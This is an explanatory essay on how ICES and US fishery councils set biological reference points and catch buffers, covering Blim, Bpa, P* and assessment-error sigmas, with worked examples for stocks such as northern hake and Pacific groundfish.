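The argument for using Bloss, a stock's lowest observed biomass, as the limit (Blim) is that no one has seen how the stock behaves below it. But if fleets have only ever fished the stock lightly, Bloss may still be high, and using it as the limit would be too strict. ICES then uses Bloss as the precautionary point (Bpa) and leaves Blim, which lies somewhere below it, undefined. If Bloss is 100,000 tonnes, using it as Blim gives a Bpa of 140,000 tonnes with a typical margin, while using it as Bpa gives 100,000 tonnes.

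In 2000, Lassen and Sparholt of the ICES secretariat inventoried the 63 stocks with reference points. Blim was the fallback value, the lowest observed biomass, for 36 of them and came from a plot of recruitment against biomass for only six. Eleven had no Blim.

A limit of this kind depends on how far fishing has already reduced a stock. If two stocks are equally productive, the one that has been fished down more gets the lower limit. A further decline in the stock can also make the limit out of date. By 2002 some stocks had fallen below their old Bloss without any visible effect on recruitment, and scientists had to decide whether the limit had been too high or the damage had not shown yet.

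Each new assessment re-estimates past biomass, so Bloss, the lowest observed biomass, can change even if the stock has not. De Cárdenas and colleagues checked 15 stocks whose reference points depended on Bloss. In the latest assessments, Bloss was on average 19% higher than the 1998 estimate for seven stocks and about 21% lower for the other eight. If a new assessment raises the whole biomass series by 19% but ICES keeps the old reference points, a Bpa that was 1.39 times Bloss becomes only 1.17 times Bloss, and more than half of the margin is lost. De Cárdenas and colleagues proposed defining the points relative to the stock's biomass in a chosen year, so that they would move with the assessment.

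Some scientists also wanted different limits for periods when the sea was more or less productive. Rice simulated this and advised against it. Lowering the limit in a bad period gives the fleet a one-time extra catch from the standing stock, but the stock is then too small to benefit when conditions improve. In the simulations, the catch lost over even one full cycle greatly exceeded the gain.

### From a biomass limit to a fishing limit

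Scientists derive Flim from Blim by calculating how much spawning biomass each recruit must contribute, on average and summed over the years of its life, to keep the stock steady. The saithe regression predicts 232 million recruits from 155,000 tonnes of spawners, so each recruit must contribute 0.67 kg to replace that tonnage. Heavier fishing leaves fewer fish alive to spawn, which lowers the contribution per recruit. Flim is the fishing mortality at which that contribution falls to 0.67 kg.

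The 2002 group added no margin at this step, so a stock fished at Flim would have about an even chance of being below Blim. Blim was already supposed to be cautious, and the group did not want to count the same risk twice.

In the segmented regression model, holding fishing mortality permanently above Flim leads to extinction. Recruits per tonne of spawners are constant below the change point, so a stock that cannot replace itself there cannot do so at any lower biomass. ICES's study group took this result as a warning that nobody knows what happens at such rates, not as a realistic forecast.

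### The 5% formula and the judged sigmas

The precautionary points come from the log-normal margin explained earlier, with an accepted risk of 5%:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645 × sigma)

Fpa = Flim × exp(−1.645 × sigma)

For north-east Arctic saithe, ICES set Flim at 0.45 and used a sigma of 0.3. The formula gives an Fpa of 0.27, and ICES chose 0.26. ICES used the formula only for this stock's fishing rate, and set Bpa by looking at the recruitment plot.

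Sigma varied by stock. Lassen and Sparholt's inventory, an annex to ICES's report, lists the multiples below, and the formula gives the sigma each one implies.

| Stock | Implied sigma | Bpa as a multiple of Blim |
|---|---|---|
| Faroe Plateau cod | 0.40 | 1.93 |
| Kattegat cod | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Blue whiting | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| North Sea haddock | 0.20 | 1.4 |

Most of these values were expert judgements rather than measurements. In the same inventory, fifteen stocks have a factor of 1.4 or close to it, including North Sea sandeel, a small, short-lived fish, and northern hake, which lives much longer. If the factors had been measured, scientists would have to be able to assess all fifteen stocks about equally well, which is unlikely.

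One of the larger sigmas came from Norwegian spring-spawning herring. Røttingen (2000), in *A review of the process leading to the establishment of … precautionary reference points*, explains that the stock had held more than 10 million tonnes of spawners before it collapsed around 1970. Norway then decided not to reopen a regular fishery until the spawning stock had recovered to 2.5 million tonnes, a level that scientists had read off a recruitment plot in 1975. That figure later became the minimum biologically acceptable level and, in 1998, Blim.

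The evidence for this limit was better than for most. Since 1970 the spawning stock had been below 2.5 million tonnes in 18 years, and 17 of those years had produced poor year classes. The exception was 1983, when a spawning stock of only about half a million tonnes produced a good one. The 12 years above the limit included two strong year classes and three or four average ones.

The evidence for the margin was much weaker. A working group looked at how far successive assessments had disagreed since 1990 and judged that a sigma of 0.4 would be appropriate. This gives a Bpa of 4.8 million tonnes, which the group rounded to 5 million. Røttingen writes that the number rested on a "subjective feeling" for the uncertainty. A later calculation, which resampled only the survey data, produced a sigma of 0.17. That would put Bpa at 3.3 million tonnes of herring, 1.5 million less than a sigma of 0.4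 gives. The working group suspected that 0.4 might be too high, but the survey calculation left out errors in the catch and tagging data and could not reveal a mistake in the model.

Herring managers did discuss risk, as ICES had invited them to. ICES had proposed an Fpa of 0.15 and a catch ceiling of 1.5 million tonnes. Simulations under those two rules put the chance of the stock falling to Blim within ten years at 21% in 1998, 19% in 1999 and 14% in 2000. In 1999 the European Union, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and Russia agreed on a maximum fishing mortality of 0.125, and Røttingen suggests that they found the risk too high. They dropped the ceiling, but it would not have limited the catch in 2001. The agreed rate allowed 753,000 tonnes that year, and a rate of 0.15 would have allowed 894,000 tonnes.

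ICES welcomed the stricter rate but kept its own Fpa at 0.15. As far as Røttingen could tell, its committee never discussed whether a risk of 14 to 21% counted as low. If the stock fell below Bpa, the managers' plan committed them to adapt the fishing rate in light of scientific estimates at the time and to ensure a safe and rapid recovery, but it did not specify how much the rate would fall.

### A 5% risk that was nearer 30%

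In 2002, Sparholt and Bertelsen, who both served as secretaries to the advisory committee, checked the sigmas that had been set by judgement against experience with 33 stocks from 1988 to 1999. ICES reports that they found factors of 1.41, 1.51 and 1.64 left an average chance of about 30% that a stock assessed at Bpa was really below Blim. Lowering that chance to the intended 5% would have required a factor of 2.85.

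If the errors are log-normal and unbiased, a factor of 2.85 corresponds to a sigma of 0.64, two to three times the values behind the factors they tested. With that sigma, a stock with the haddock factor of 1.4 would have a 30% chance of being below Blim when assessed at Bpa. Even Faroe Plateau cod, which has the widest margin in the table, would have a 15% chance.

The finding agrees with later work by Ralston and colleagues on the American west coast, where the disagreement between assessments was about twice the error estimated within a single assessment. The 2002 study group gave the same explanation, that a model's error estimate leaves out the effects of wrong assumptions and persistent bias.

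A factor of 2.85 would have been impractical. Caddy and Mahon's rule of thumb puts Blim at 20% of the unfished biomass, so Bpa would be at 57%. In the simple parabola the largest sustainable catch comes at 50%, so ICES would have advised cuts even for a stock at that level. The factor was also an average over 33 stocks, and would have been too large for some and too small for others. The much smaller ratios for Celtic Sea cod and northern hake show that ICES did not adopt it as a standard.

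### Taking the margin from past errors

The 2002 study group proposed replacing the assumed sigma with measured assessment errors for each stock. Scientists would repeat each past assessment using only the data available at the time. They would then compare the resulting spawning biomass estimate with the best current estimate for the same year, which reflects what has been learned since.

They plot the current estimates on the horizontal axis and the original ones on the vertical axis, then draw a line from the origin so that only the accepted share of the points lies above it. The slope of the line is the ratio of Bpa to Blim. Suppose there are 20 pairs of estimates, one for each year. The original estimate was at most 1.7 times the current one in 19 of the years and 2.1 times in the other. A line with a slope of 1.7 leaves one point in 20 above it, so at a 5% risk Bpa would be 1.7 times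 Blim.

Unlike the formula, this method allows for bias. If assessments of a stock are usually too high, the points are higher on the plot, which widens the margin. The method also needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

For Fpa the group proposed a similar comparison. Scientists take the catch that an old forecast recommended for an intended fishing mortality and calculate the mortality it would have caused, given their current estimate of the stock. They repeat this for a range of intended rates, and Fpa is the highest intended rate that seldom led to a resulting rate above Flim. Because the calculation uses the recommended catch rather than the actual catch, it leaves out catches above quota. The group excluded that error from both points because it judged that nobody could quantify it.

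The method needs a long series of assessments. With 20 years of data, the estimate of a 5% risk depends on one or two bad years. The "true" biomass is also only a later estimate. If fishers have always under-reported their catches, or the model has always assumed the wrong death rate, the old and new figures can agree and both be wrong. The study group had no time to try the method on real stocks, and ICES reported that the work was unfinished.

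### Barents Sea capelin

Scientists recalculate the margin for Barents Sea capelin every year, because capelin are short-lived and last year's stock is a poor guide to this year's. Each September they estimate the stock from research vessels, using trawls and echo sounders. They then project the mature stock forward to the spawning season, with a range of outcomes that reflects uncertainty in the survey and in what happens over the winter. From this they work out the catch that would leave a 5% chance of spawning biomass ending up below Blim.

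So this stock has a fixed limit and a fixed risk but no fixed Bpa. Suppose the limit is 200,000 tonnes and the forecast error is log-normal. In a year when sigma is 0.3, managers must set the catch so that the median forecast of the remaining stock is 328,000 tonnes. If bad weather spoils the survey and sigma rises to 0.5, the median forecast must be 455,000 tonnes, and the fleet loses 127,000 tonnes of catch. The dolphin rule has the same effect.

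The 5% still covers only the errors that scientists include in the forecast. The method suits a fishery that is surveyed shortly before the season and where one spawning season decides the outcome, but most ICES stocks contain many age groups, and their catch limits are based on older data.

### Points with the same name and different meanings

Hauge and colleagues (2007) raised a different objection to the framework, arguing that ICES defined its reference points inconsistently and in some cases ran its formulas backwards. Lassen and Sparholt's inventory, which ICES reprinted in 2003, contains many examples.

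The old minimum acceptable level became Blim for five stocks and Bpa for six. For Barents Sea capelin, the lowest spawning biomass that had produced an outstanding year class became Blim, while for western horse mackerel the biomass that had produced the exceptional 1982 year class became Bpa. The Bpa for Bay of Biscay anchovy was meant to keep the stock above Blim after a year of weak recruitment, so it covered natural variation, whereas the standard formula covers assessment error. For cod west of Scotland, ICES originally set Bpa at 25,000 tonnes, where good recruitment was probable, then lowered it to 22,000 "due to an extended period of stock decline", which is close to the opposite of what a precautionary point is for.

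Running the formula backwards means starting with Bpa and dividing to get Blim. ICES did this for herring in the Gulf of Riga, where Blim is 0.71 times Bpa, and for sole in the Skagerrak and Kattegat, where it is 0.72 times. It also derived Flim from Fpa for North Sea haddock and Faroe Plateau cod. The arithmetic is harmless if the precautionary point is sound, but the limit no longer has any biological evidence of its own. It also responds to uncertainty in the wrong direction. With Bpa fixed at 100,000 tonnes, a sigma of 0.2 puts Blim at 72,000 tonnes and a sigma of 0.4 puts it at 52,000, so the less scientists know about the stock, the lower the limit. (The inventory also gives the Fpa of Kattegat cod as 1.638 times Flim, which would put the precautionary rate well above the limit. Presumably somebody multiplied where they should have divided.)

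Lassen and Sparholt had noticed the variety but wrote that they could not tell how much of it came from real differences between stocks and how much from inconsistent criteria.

Defenders of this variety argue that the data differ too much between stocks for one method to work. For two redfish stocks, ICES had no usable biomass estimate and set the limit at 20% of the highest survey index. Norwegian spring-spawning herring depend on a few very large year classes, so scientists thought an Flim would be meaningless. Estimating a change point requires decades of data and a stock that has been both large and small. Many people inside ICES still think one method cannot suit every stock. Nielsen, Linke and Holm, in *Navigating dilemmas with formalization of advisory processes*, interviewed practitioners who valued the standard procedures but also defended departures from them when a stock's circumstances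 were unusual.

The defence is convincing for Blim, because scientists can hardly find the limit in the same way for a stock with 39 years of recruitment data and a stock with only a survey index. It is less convincing for the margin, where part of the complaint is that ICES varied its method too little. ICES gave sandeel and hake the same factor of 1.4, although it could have looked up the past errors in their assessments, which differed between the two stocks.

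## The United States sizes buffers by the probability of overfishing (1998 to 2011)

ICES's study group proposed basing the margin on past assessment errors but had no time to try it. In 2011, scientists on the American west coast did something similar by measuring how far successive assessments of the same stock disagreed. American scientists had started in 1998 with a much cruder rule, a flat cut of 25%.

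### Three-quarters of FMSY

The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main American fisheries law, requires managers to prevent overfishing while achieving the "optimum yield" from each fishery. Eight regional councils write the fishing plans. Guidelines from 1998 told the councils to keep targets "safely below" limits and to be more cautious about less-understood stocks, but gave no number. Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues tried to supply one in *Technical Guidance On the Use of Precautionary Approaches* (1998). Restrepo had led the simulations of northern cod quotas, and the team also included Wade, whose simulations had produced the percentile for marine mammals.

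A council could decide how often it was willing to exceed the limit, then lower its target until simulated fisheries exceeded the limit no more often than that. Restrepo and colleagues recommended a chance of no more than 20 to 30%, and certainly less than 50%.

Alternatively, a council could weigh how bad each outcome would be, which Caddy and McGarvey's rule had left out. A risk-neutral manager maximises the average long-term catch, while a risk-averse manager maximises the average of its logarithm, which gives poor catches more weight. Suppose one policy offers an even chance of 20,000 or 40,000 tonnes a year, and another offers a certain 29,000. The first policy has the higher average, 30,000 tonnes, but a risk-averse manager prefers the second because the logarithmic scale makes the gamble equivalent to a certain 28,300. Restrepo and colleagues suggested using the risk-neutral solution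 as the limit and the risk-averse one as the target. In their example, the gap between the two widens as the estimates become less certain. The council doesn't have to choose an acceptable probability of overfishing, although using the logarithm is itself a decision about risk.

Both methods require an analysis of each stock. For councils that had none, the default was to fish at 75% of FMSY, and to reduce that rate in proportion once biomass fell below a fraction c of BMSY:

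F = 0.75 × FMSY × B / (c × BMSY).

The fraction c is usually 1 minus the natural mortality rate. If natural mortality is 0.2, the cuts start at 80% of BMSY.

The default reduces yield only slightly because the yield curve is fairly flat near its top. At 75% of FMSY, the invented stock from the first section settles at 250,000 tonnes instead of 200,000 and yields 37,500 tonnes a year, which is 94% of its MSY. Restrepo and colleagues got similar results from a more realistic model with age groups. Across a wide range of life histories, yield was at most 6% below MSY, and the stock ended up 25 to 31% above BMSY.

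The 25% cut does not depend on how much scientists know, although the guidelines said it should. If the error in the fishing rate relative to its limit is log-normal, the cut leaves an 8% chance of overfishing when sigma is 0.2 and a 34% chance when sigma is 0.72. Restrepo and colleagues warned that the cut might not perform well for every stock and could be too weak for a depleted one. In one simulation, a stock that started at half of BMSY had an even chance of recovering within ten years only if fishing was held to about half of FMSY.

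### From the overfishing limit to a catch target

The 1998 guidelines did not have the force of law, and councils could try to prevent overfishing with size limits, trip limits or restrictions on days at sea, without capping the total catch. In 2006 Congress required each fishery to have an annual catch limit, set so that "overfishing does not occur". The National Marine Fisheries Service gave the deadlines as 2010 for stocks already subject to overfishing and 2011 for the rest. When NOAA (2009) released new guidance, it explained that a council may set the limit lower than its scientists recommend but not higher.

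Read literally, the law allows no overfishing. But Shertzer, Prager and Williams pointed out in *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels* (2008) that fishing arguably always carries some risk of it. The National Marine Fisheries Service therefore interpreted the requirement in terms of probability in its new guidance, *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Annual Catch Limits; National Standard Guidelines* (2009), and divided the work between scientists and councils.

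| Quantity | Who sets it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit (OFL) | Scientists | The catch from fishing the current stock at FMSY |
| Acceptable biological catch (ABC) | The council's scientific committee | The OFL, reduced for scientific uncertainty |
| Annual catch limit | The council | At or below the ABC |
| Annual catch target (optional) | The council | Below the catch limit, to allow for imperfect control of the boats |

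The OFL rises and falls with the stock's biomass. For the invented stock, it is 40,000 tonnes when biomass is 200,000 tonnes and 30,000 tonnes when biomass is 150,000. A fleet that keeps to it avoids the old mistake of taking the full MSY from a shrunken stock. If the catch exceeds the annual limit, the council must take corrective measures, such as lowering the next year's catch. The target is partly meant to keep such overruns infrequent.

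P* is the chance that the ABC exceeds the true OFL. It may not be higher than 50% and should be lower. The scientists estimate sigma, and the council chooses P* because how much risk to accept is a policy question. Members of the councils' scientific committees endorsed this division at a meeting in the Virgin Islands in November 2009, according to *Report of a National SSC Workshop* (Witherell, 2010).

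People at the meeting disagreed about how much a council should know before it chooses a policy. The New England council had recently preferred a 17% buffer for herring, although its scientific committee had recommended 40%, and some people accused it of cherry-picking. Mike Sissenwine compared the council to someone buying insurance, who may reasonably change policies after learning that a smaller deductible costs only a few dollars more. Rick Methot agreed that councils should see the "rate sheets" first. Doug Gregory, who chaired the Gulf of Mexico's scientific committee, said that southeastern councils had to choose without this information because their scientists had no probability distributions to show them.

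The insurance comparison is fair, but it also shows a weakness in the division of labour. A council that knows how much catch each value of P* allows can choose the catch it wants and then pick the P* that allows it.

### How P* turns into a catch

Caddy and McGarvey had placed a target fishing rate below a limit that they treated as exactly known. Prager and colleagues allowed the limit to be uncertain as well. Their calculation takes each possible value of the limit, works out the chance that fishing mortality exceeds it, and weights that chance by how likely the value is:

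P(F > Flim) = sum over all L of P(Flim = L) × P(F > L).

Suppose managers aim for an F of 0.15, and the F they achieve has a log-normal error with a sigma of 0.2. If the limit is certainly 0.20, the chance of exceeding it is 7.5%. If the limit is equally likely to be 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25, the three chances are 50%, 7.5% and 0.5%, and their average is 19%. To get back to 7.5%, managers would have to lower the target to 0.128. Uncertainty about the limit raises the risk, even though the limit is as likely to be above 0.20 as below it, because the low value adds much more risk than the high value removes. For a continuous distribution of limits, the average is calculated with an integral instead of a sum.

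This produces a fishing rate, but the law requires a catch in tonnes. The same catch is a light harvest from a large stock and a heavy one from a small stock, so the conversion brings in the uncertainty about biomass. Shertzer and colleagues handled it by simulation:

1. Create thousands of copies of the stock that differ in abundance and age structure as much as the assessment is uncertain.
2. Choose a trial catch target, and give each copy an actual catch that differs from it as much as real catches would.
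3. Calculate the fishing mortality in each copy, and use the formula above to find the chance of overfishing.
4. Raise or lower the trial catch until that chance equals P*.
5. Take the catches, add recruits, subtract natural deaths, and repeat for the next year.

As a simplified example, suppose five copies of the invented stock have biomasses of 140,000, 170,000, 200,000, 230,000 and 260,000 tonnes, FMSY is known to be 0.2, and boats take exactly the catch they are allowed. A catch of 40,000 tonnes would cause overfishing in the two smallest copies, a probability of 40%. With a P* of 0.2, the catch limit is 34,000 tonnes, the largest catch that would cause overfishing in only one of the five.

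Shertzer and colleagues applied the method to gag, a grouper caught off the south-eastern United States, using 10,000 copies. The assessment had found overfishing, and in the simulations the probability of overfishing was above one half until the new catch limits took effect, then stayed at P*. More precise control of the boats allowed a larger catch at the same risk. A stricter P* reduced the catch at first, but the stock then grew faster, so the difference in catch between strict and lenient values shrank over time.

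The gag assessment gave no error for the number of fish in each age group, so Shertzer and colleagues assumed that the error equaled the year-to-year variation in recruitment. The buffer a simulation produces is only as reliable as such assumptions, however elaborate the simulation is.

When biomass is the only uncertain quantity and its error is log-normal, no simulation is necessary, because the margin formula from the first section gives the ABC directly:

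ABC = OFL × exp(−z × sigma),

where z is 0.126 for a P* of 0.45, 0.253 for 0.40 and 0.674 for 0.25.

P* is the probability of overfishing in a single year, like the probability in Caddy and McGarvey's rule. If the errors are independent, the chance of overfishing at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − P*)^n. Over five years, that is 67% for a P* of 0.2 and 95% for a P* of 0.45.

Real errors are not independent, since a council may rely on the same assessment for several years. In the extreme case where one error lasts for all five years, a P* of 0.2 gives a 20% chance of any overfishing, but if overfishing happens, it continues for all five years. The expected number of years of overfishing is one in both cases. Independent errors carry a higher chance of at least one year of overfishing (67%) but are less harmful, because a stock recovers more easily from scattered years of overfishing than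 from a long run of them.

### Why stacked buffers cut more than intended

Boats do not catch exactly what managers allow. In Hawaii's fishery for deep-water snappers and grouper, they exceeded the annual limit by 7% and 9% in its first two seasons. A council can account for this by setting a catch target in one of two ways.

The sequential method treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Scientists first reduce the OFL to an ABC to account for scientific uncertainty, and the council then reduces the ABC to a target to account for uncertainty about how much the boats will catch. The integrated method accounts for both in one calculation and sets the target so that the overall chance of overfishing equals the accepted value.

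For example, suppose the scientific sigma is 0.36, the sigma for the boats is 0.2, and the accepted probability is 25% throughout. With an OFL of 40,000 tonnes, the methods give these targets.

| Method | Catch target | Cut from the OFL | Actual chance of overfishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30,300 t | 24% | 25% |
| Sequential | 27,400 t | 31% | 18% |

The sequential method in effect adds the two sigmas, which gives 0.56. But independent errors partly cancel. In some years the boats overshoot when scientists have underestimated the stock, so no overfishing occurs. The correct combined sigma is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(0.36² + 0.2²), or 0.41. The sequential method covers each error as if the other always made matters worse, so this fishery loses another 2,900 tonnes a year.

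The law steers councils towards the sequential method, because scientists recommend the ABC and councils set the limits and targets below it. A council that knows another buffer will follow can compensate by accepting a higher P*, and values from 0.25 to just under 0.5 are then reasonable. This is also a reason not to judge P* on its own, since a P* of 0.4 followed by a cautious target may be safer than a P* of 0.3 with no target.

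### Measuring sigma on the west coast

To use the formula, the Pacific council's scientists needed a value for sigma. As the first section mentioned, Ralston and colleagues found that assessments disagreed with each other about twice as much as their own error estimates implied. The council's scientific committee had this work done for the new law and used the result directly to set catch limits.

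Ralston and colleagues collected 81 assessments of 17 relatively well-studied stocks, ranging from two assessments for chilipepper, a rockfish, to fifteen for Pacific whiting. They left out routine updates, which add new data but allow little change to the model, and used at most the latest 20 years of biomass estimates. For each stock and year, they averaged the logarithms of the estimates and subtracted that average from each logarithm. For example, if three assessments give a stock's biomass in the same year as 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000 tonnes, the deviations are −0.22, 0 and 0.22, and their standard deviation is 0.22.

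Pooling the deviations for all 17 stocks gave a sigma of 0.358 (rounded to 0.36), which corresponds to an average error of 37%. Pacific sardine was the only stock whose own assessment reported a larger error.

Sigma depends somewhat on how disagreement is measured. Averaged over the stocks, it was 0.34 using deviations from the mean, 0.31 using deviations from the newest assessment, and 0.38 using comparisons of every pair. At the 2009 workshop, Ralston had presented an estimate of 0.48, also based on pairs. The ratio of two estimates contains the errors of both, so it exaggerates the error in one by a factor of √2, and the later paper corrected for this. With a P* of 0.40, the lower sigma reduced the buffer from about 12% to 9%.

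Sigma varied much more among individual stocks. It was 0.10 for darkblotched rockfish and 0.92 for shortspine thornyhead, whose estimated biomass changed greatly in 2005 after new information about which sizes of fish the nets catch. Ralston and colleagues still recommended a single value for all stocks, because a species with only three assessments may show close agreement by luck, and they found no evidence that sigma differed between rockfish, flatfish and other groups. A single value was also practical, since the council's groundfish plan covered about 90 species and scientists had assessed fewer than 30% of them.

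The case for pooling is reasonable, but it can leave stocks like the thornyhead with too small a buffer. With a P* of 0.45 and the common sigma, the thornyhead's ABC was 96% of its OFL. If its own sigma of 0.92 is closer to the truth, the chance of overfishing was 48%, compared with 50% with no buffer.

Ralston and colleagues called 0.36 a lower bound. It leaves out errors in forecasts and in FMSY. It also leaves out any mistake common to all assessments of a stock, and successive assessments share most of their data and often their authors.

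For stocks with less data, the scientific committee doubled sigma to 0.72, and for those with very little data it quadrupled sigma to 1.44. The committee chose these multiples by judgement, on the principle that scientists cannot be more certain about a stock they know less about. Models with little data nevertheless often produce narrower error ranges, because they treat more of their assumptions as fixed. By raising sigma as the data get worse, the committee made sure that better data would normally allow a larger catch.

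### What the numbers do to the catch

The table gives the ABC as a share of the OFL. The council used the first two probability columns, and the last column shows the share that the ICES standard of 5% would give.

| Data on the stock | Sigma | P* = 0.45 | P* = 0.40 | P* = 0.25 | P* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.36 | 96% | 91% | 78% | 55% |
| Moderate | 0.72 | 91% | 83% | 62% | 31% |
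| Poor | 1.44 | 83% | 69% | 38% | 9% |

The council chose a P* of 0.45 for all its well-studied stocks and, with some exceptions, 0.40 for the others. The buffer for scientific uncertainty therefore reduced the catch of a well-studied stock by only 4%, although the typical error in its biomass estimate was 37%.

Many stocks had protection beyond the scientific buffer. The 2011 catch limits for widow and canary rockfish were 12% and 17% of their OFLs because both stocks were under rebuilding plans. The council also cut some limits for ecological or economic reasons. But for 14 of the 36 stocks and groups on its list, the limit equalled the ABC, so the scientific buffer was the only one apart from any catch target.

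When P* is this close to 0.5, an error in sigma has little effect on the chance of overfishing. If the true sigma for a well-studied stock is 0.72 instead of 0.36, the chance rises only from 45% to 47.5%. An assessment that runs 10% too high has a larger effect, raising the chance from 45% to 56%. Errors in sigma matter more when P* is small. A council that accepted a 5% chance and used a sigma of 0.36 would face a 21% chance if the true sigma were 0.72, much as ICES's intended 5% turned out to be nearer 30%.

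### What the other councils chose

By 2010 the councils had considered or adopted a wide range of probabilities.

| Council | Accepted probability of overfishing |
|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.45 for well-studied groundfish, usually 0.40 for others |
| New England | 0.25 for scallops, after considering 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Gulf of Mexico | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| South Atlantic | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 0 to 0.5 |
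| Western Pacific | 0 to 0.5 for some stocks |
| North Pacific | 0.1 to 0.5 under study for crabs; about 0.12 implied for groundfish |
| Caribbean | None |

Values of P* from different councils are comparable only if the councils count the same errors. The North Pacific council, which manages fisheries off Alaska, looks the most cautious, but its analysts counted only the statistical error in surveys and assessments. The council already had buffers for groundfish, and the analysts calculated afterwards what probability of overfishing those buffers implied. Stocks in one of the council's main categories had an average buffer of 17%. With Ralston and colleagues' sigma of 0.36, a 17% buffer leaves a 30% chance of overfishing.

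The 1998 default remained in use in New England, where the scientific committee used 75% of FMSY for fifteen groundfish stocks, including both cod stocks. This 25% cut is close to the 22% cut that a P* of 0.25 gives for a well-studied stock.

The South Atlantic's scientists proposed to start P*, the acceptable probability of overfishing, at 50% and subtract up to 10 points for each of four factors: the information in the assessment, how fully it described its uncertainty, the state of the stock, and the species' vulnerability to fishing. Red porgy, which was rebuilding, lost 15 points, leaving a P* of 35%. Under this method, uncertainty can count twice, by widening the error distribution and by lowering P*. Some scientists at the 2009 workshop thought it more logical to correct the distribution instead of lowering P*.

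Lowering P* also achieves little if the reported error is far too small. If the model for a poorly known stock gives a sigma of only 0.09, even the South Atlantic's lowest P* of 0.10 cuts the catch by just 11%. The Pacific council would use a sigma of 1.44 for a stock with poor data, which would cut the catch by 31% even with a much more lenient P* of 0.40. The Pacific method works better when models understate their error, and it keeps the scientific judgement separate from the policy choice.

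Where scientists had only catch records, some councils calculated probabilities from the variation in landings rather than from estimates of the stock. For stocks whose recent landings experts think are safe, the Gulf Council's *Acceptable Biological Catch control rule* sets the OFL at average landings plus two standard deviations. By default, it sets the ABC at the average plus one, which it describes as a 16% risk of exceeding the OFL. If landings average 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 10, the ABC is 110 tonnes. If the standard deviation is 40, the ABC is 140. The ABC therefore rises as landings become more erratic, whereas a precautionary buffer would lower it as uncertainty grew. The protection comes instead from the experts' judgement that the stock is lightly fished. Where recent landings may be unsustainable, the default ABC is 75% of the average.

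The Caribbean council's scientists could not estimate an OFL for most stocks. For stocks already subject to overfishing, they recommended limiting the fishery to what they needed to collect data and requiring all participants to follow the sampling rules. They later said they did not want to close fisheries by default in the meantime. They could set an ABC only for severely overfished and vulnerable species, and they set it at zero.

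### Why ICES could use 5% and the councils could not

A 5% chance of overfishing, with a sigma of 0.36, would cut the catch of even a well-studied and healthy stock by 45%. The invented stock's 40,000 tonnes would become 22,000. ICES could ask for 5% because its biomass buffer takes effect only when a stock comes near its limit. A stock far above Bpa loses no catch to that buffer, whereas the cut from OFL to ABC applies to every stock every year. (ICES also used 5% for a fishing rate, but the limit in that case was Flim, the rate that would eventually bring the stock down to Blim, and not FMSY.)

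One year of overfishing also does much less damage than a fall below Blim. Suppose the invented stock's Blim is 80,000 tonnes, a fifth of its unfished biomass. If an unbiased assessment with a sigma of 0.36 puts the stock at 200,000 tonnes, the chance that it is really below Blim is about 1 in 200. The council can therefore accept a 45% chance of exceeding the rate limit while the chance of being below the biomass limit stays well under 5%.

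That protection comes from the distance between BMSY and Blim, and it disappears as the stock declines. When the stock is estimated at 100,000 tonnes, the chance that it is below Blim is 27%, whatever P* the council has chosen. The Pacific council relied on a separate rule to protect declining stocks, which reduces the catch once biomass falls below 40% of its unfished level and ends directed fishing at 10%.

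A P* of 0.45 is still hard to reconcile with the earlier standards. The Fish Stocks Agreement called for a "very low" risk of exceeding limits and made FMSY the minimum standard for those limits, and Restrepo and colleagues had recommended a risk of no more than 20 to 30%. More caution would also have reduced the long-run catch only slightly. In the simple parabola, fishing at the rate implied by a P* of 0.45 yields 99.8% of MSY, and a P* of 0.25 yields 95% while leaving 16% more fish in the water. The obstacle is that moving from 0.45 to 0.25 would cut the first year's catch by 18%.

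The extra margin matters most when an assessment is wrong for a long time. If every assessment of the invented stock shows twice as many fish as there are, a fleet that takes the full ABC at a P* of 0.45 eventually reduces the stock to about 18,000 tonnes, far below Blim. At a P* of 0.25, the stock settles at 86,000 tonnes, just above Blim.

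## ICES ties its advice to a trigger and a 5% test (2010 to 2026)

The 1998 ICES framework gave managers boundaries but no fishing rate to aim for. Governments agreed at the 2002 Johannesburg summit to rebuild fisheries to MSY, and around 2010 ICES began revising its advice to reflect that goal. It now advises managers to fish a healthy stock at FMSY and to lower the rate once spawning biomass falls below a trigger, MSY Btrigger.

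When a stock is above the trigger, ICES advises the full catch allowed by its estimates of FMSY and stock size. Unlike an American council, it does not reduce that catch for uncertainty. Instead, it builds in caution through the trigger and by capping FMSY at the fishing rate that carries a 5% risk of pushing the stock below Blim.

### Three steps, worked for northern hake

ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) gives the rule for long-lived stocks with a full assessment:

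1. If the forecast spawning biomass is at or above MSY Btrigger, F = FMSY.
2. If it is below the trigger, F = FMSY × SSB / MSY Btrigger.
3. If that rate would leave the stock below Blim at the end of the forecast, ICES advises a lower catch that would bring it back above. If even a closure would not, ICES advises zero catch.

ICES's *Hake (Merluccius merluccius) in subareas 4, 6, and 7* (2025) forecast 110,427 tonnes of spawning females for northern hake, above the trigger of 78,405 tonnes, so ICES applied the full FMSY of 0.24 in its advice for 2026. The first row of the table shows the result. The other rows are rough calculations based on ICES's catch scenarios. They assume that a smaller stock would have the same mix of ages and would grow by 27% in a year without fishing, as ICES forecasts for the real stock.

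| Spawning females, start of 2026 | Step | Advised F | Advised catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,427 t (actual forecast) | 1 | 0.24 | 54,912 t |
| 70,000 t | 2 | 0.21 | about 31,000 t |
| 55,000 t | 3 | about 0.10 | about 13,000 t |
| 40,000 t | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the stock were 70,000 tonnes, it would be 37% smaller than the real one, but the catch would be 43% smaller because the fleet would take a lower share of fewer fish. The cuts become much steeper below Blim (61,563 tonnes). Below about 48,500 tonnes, even closing the fishery for a year would not bring the stock back above Blim, so the advice is zero catch.

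The hake stock was that low in 1998, at 29,079 tonnes of spawning females according to the current assessment. Today's rule would have closed the fishery. For 1998, ICES advised reducing fishing mortality by 20%, which corresponded to landings of 45,000 tonnes.

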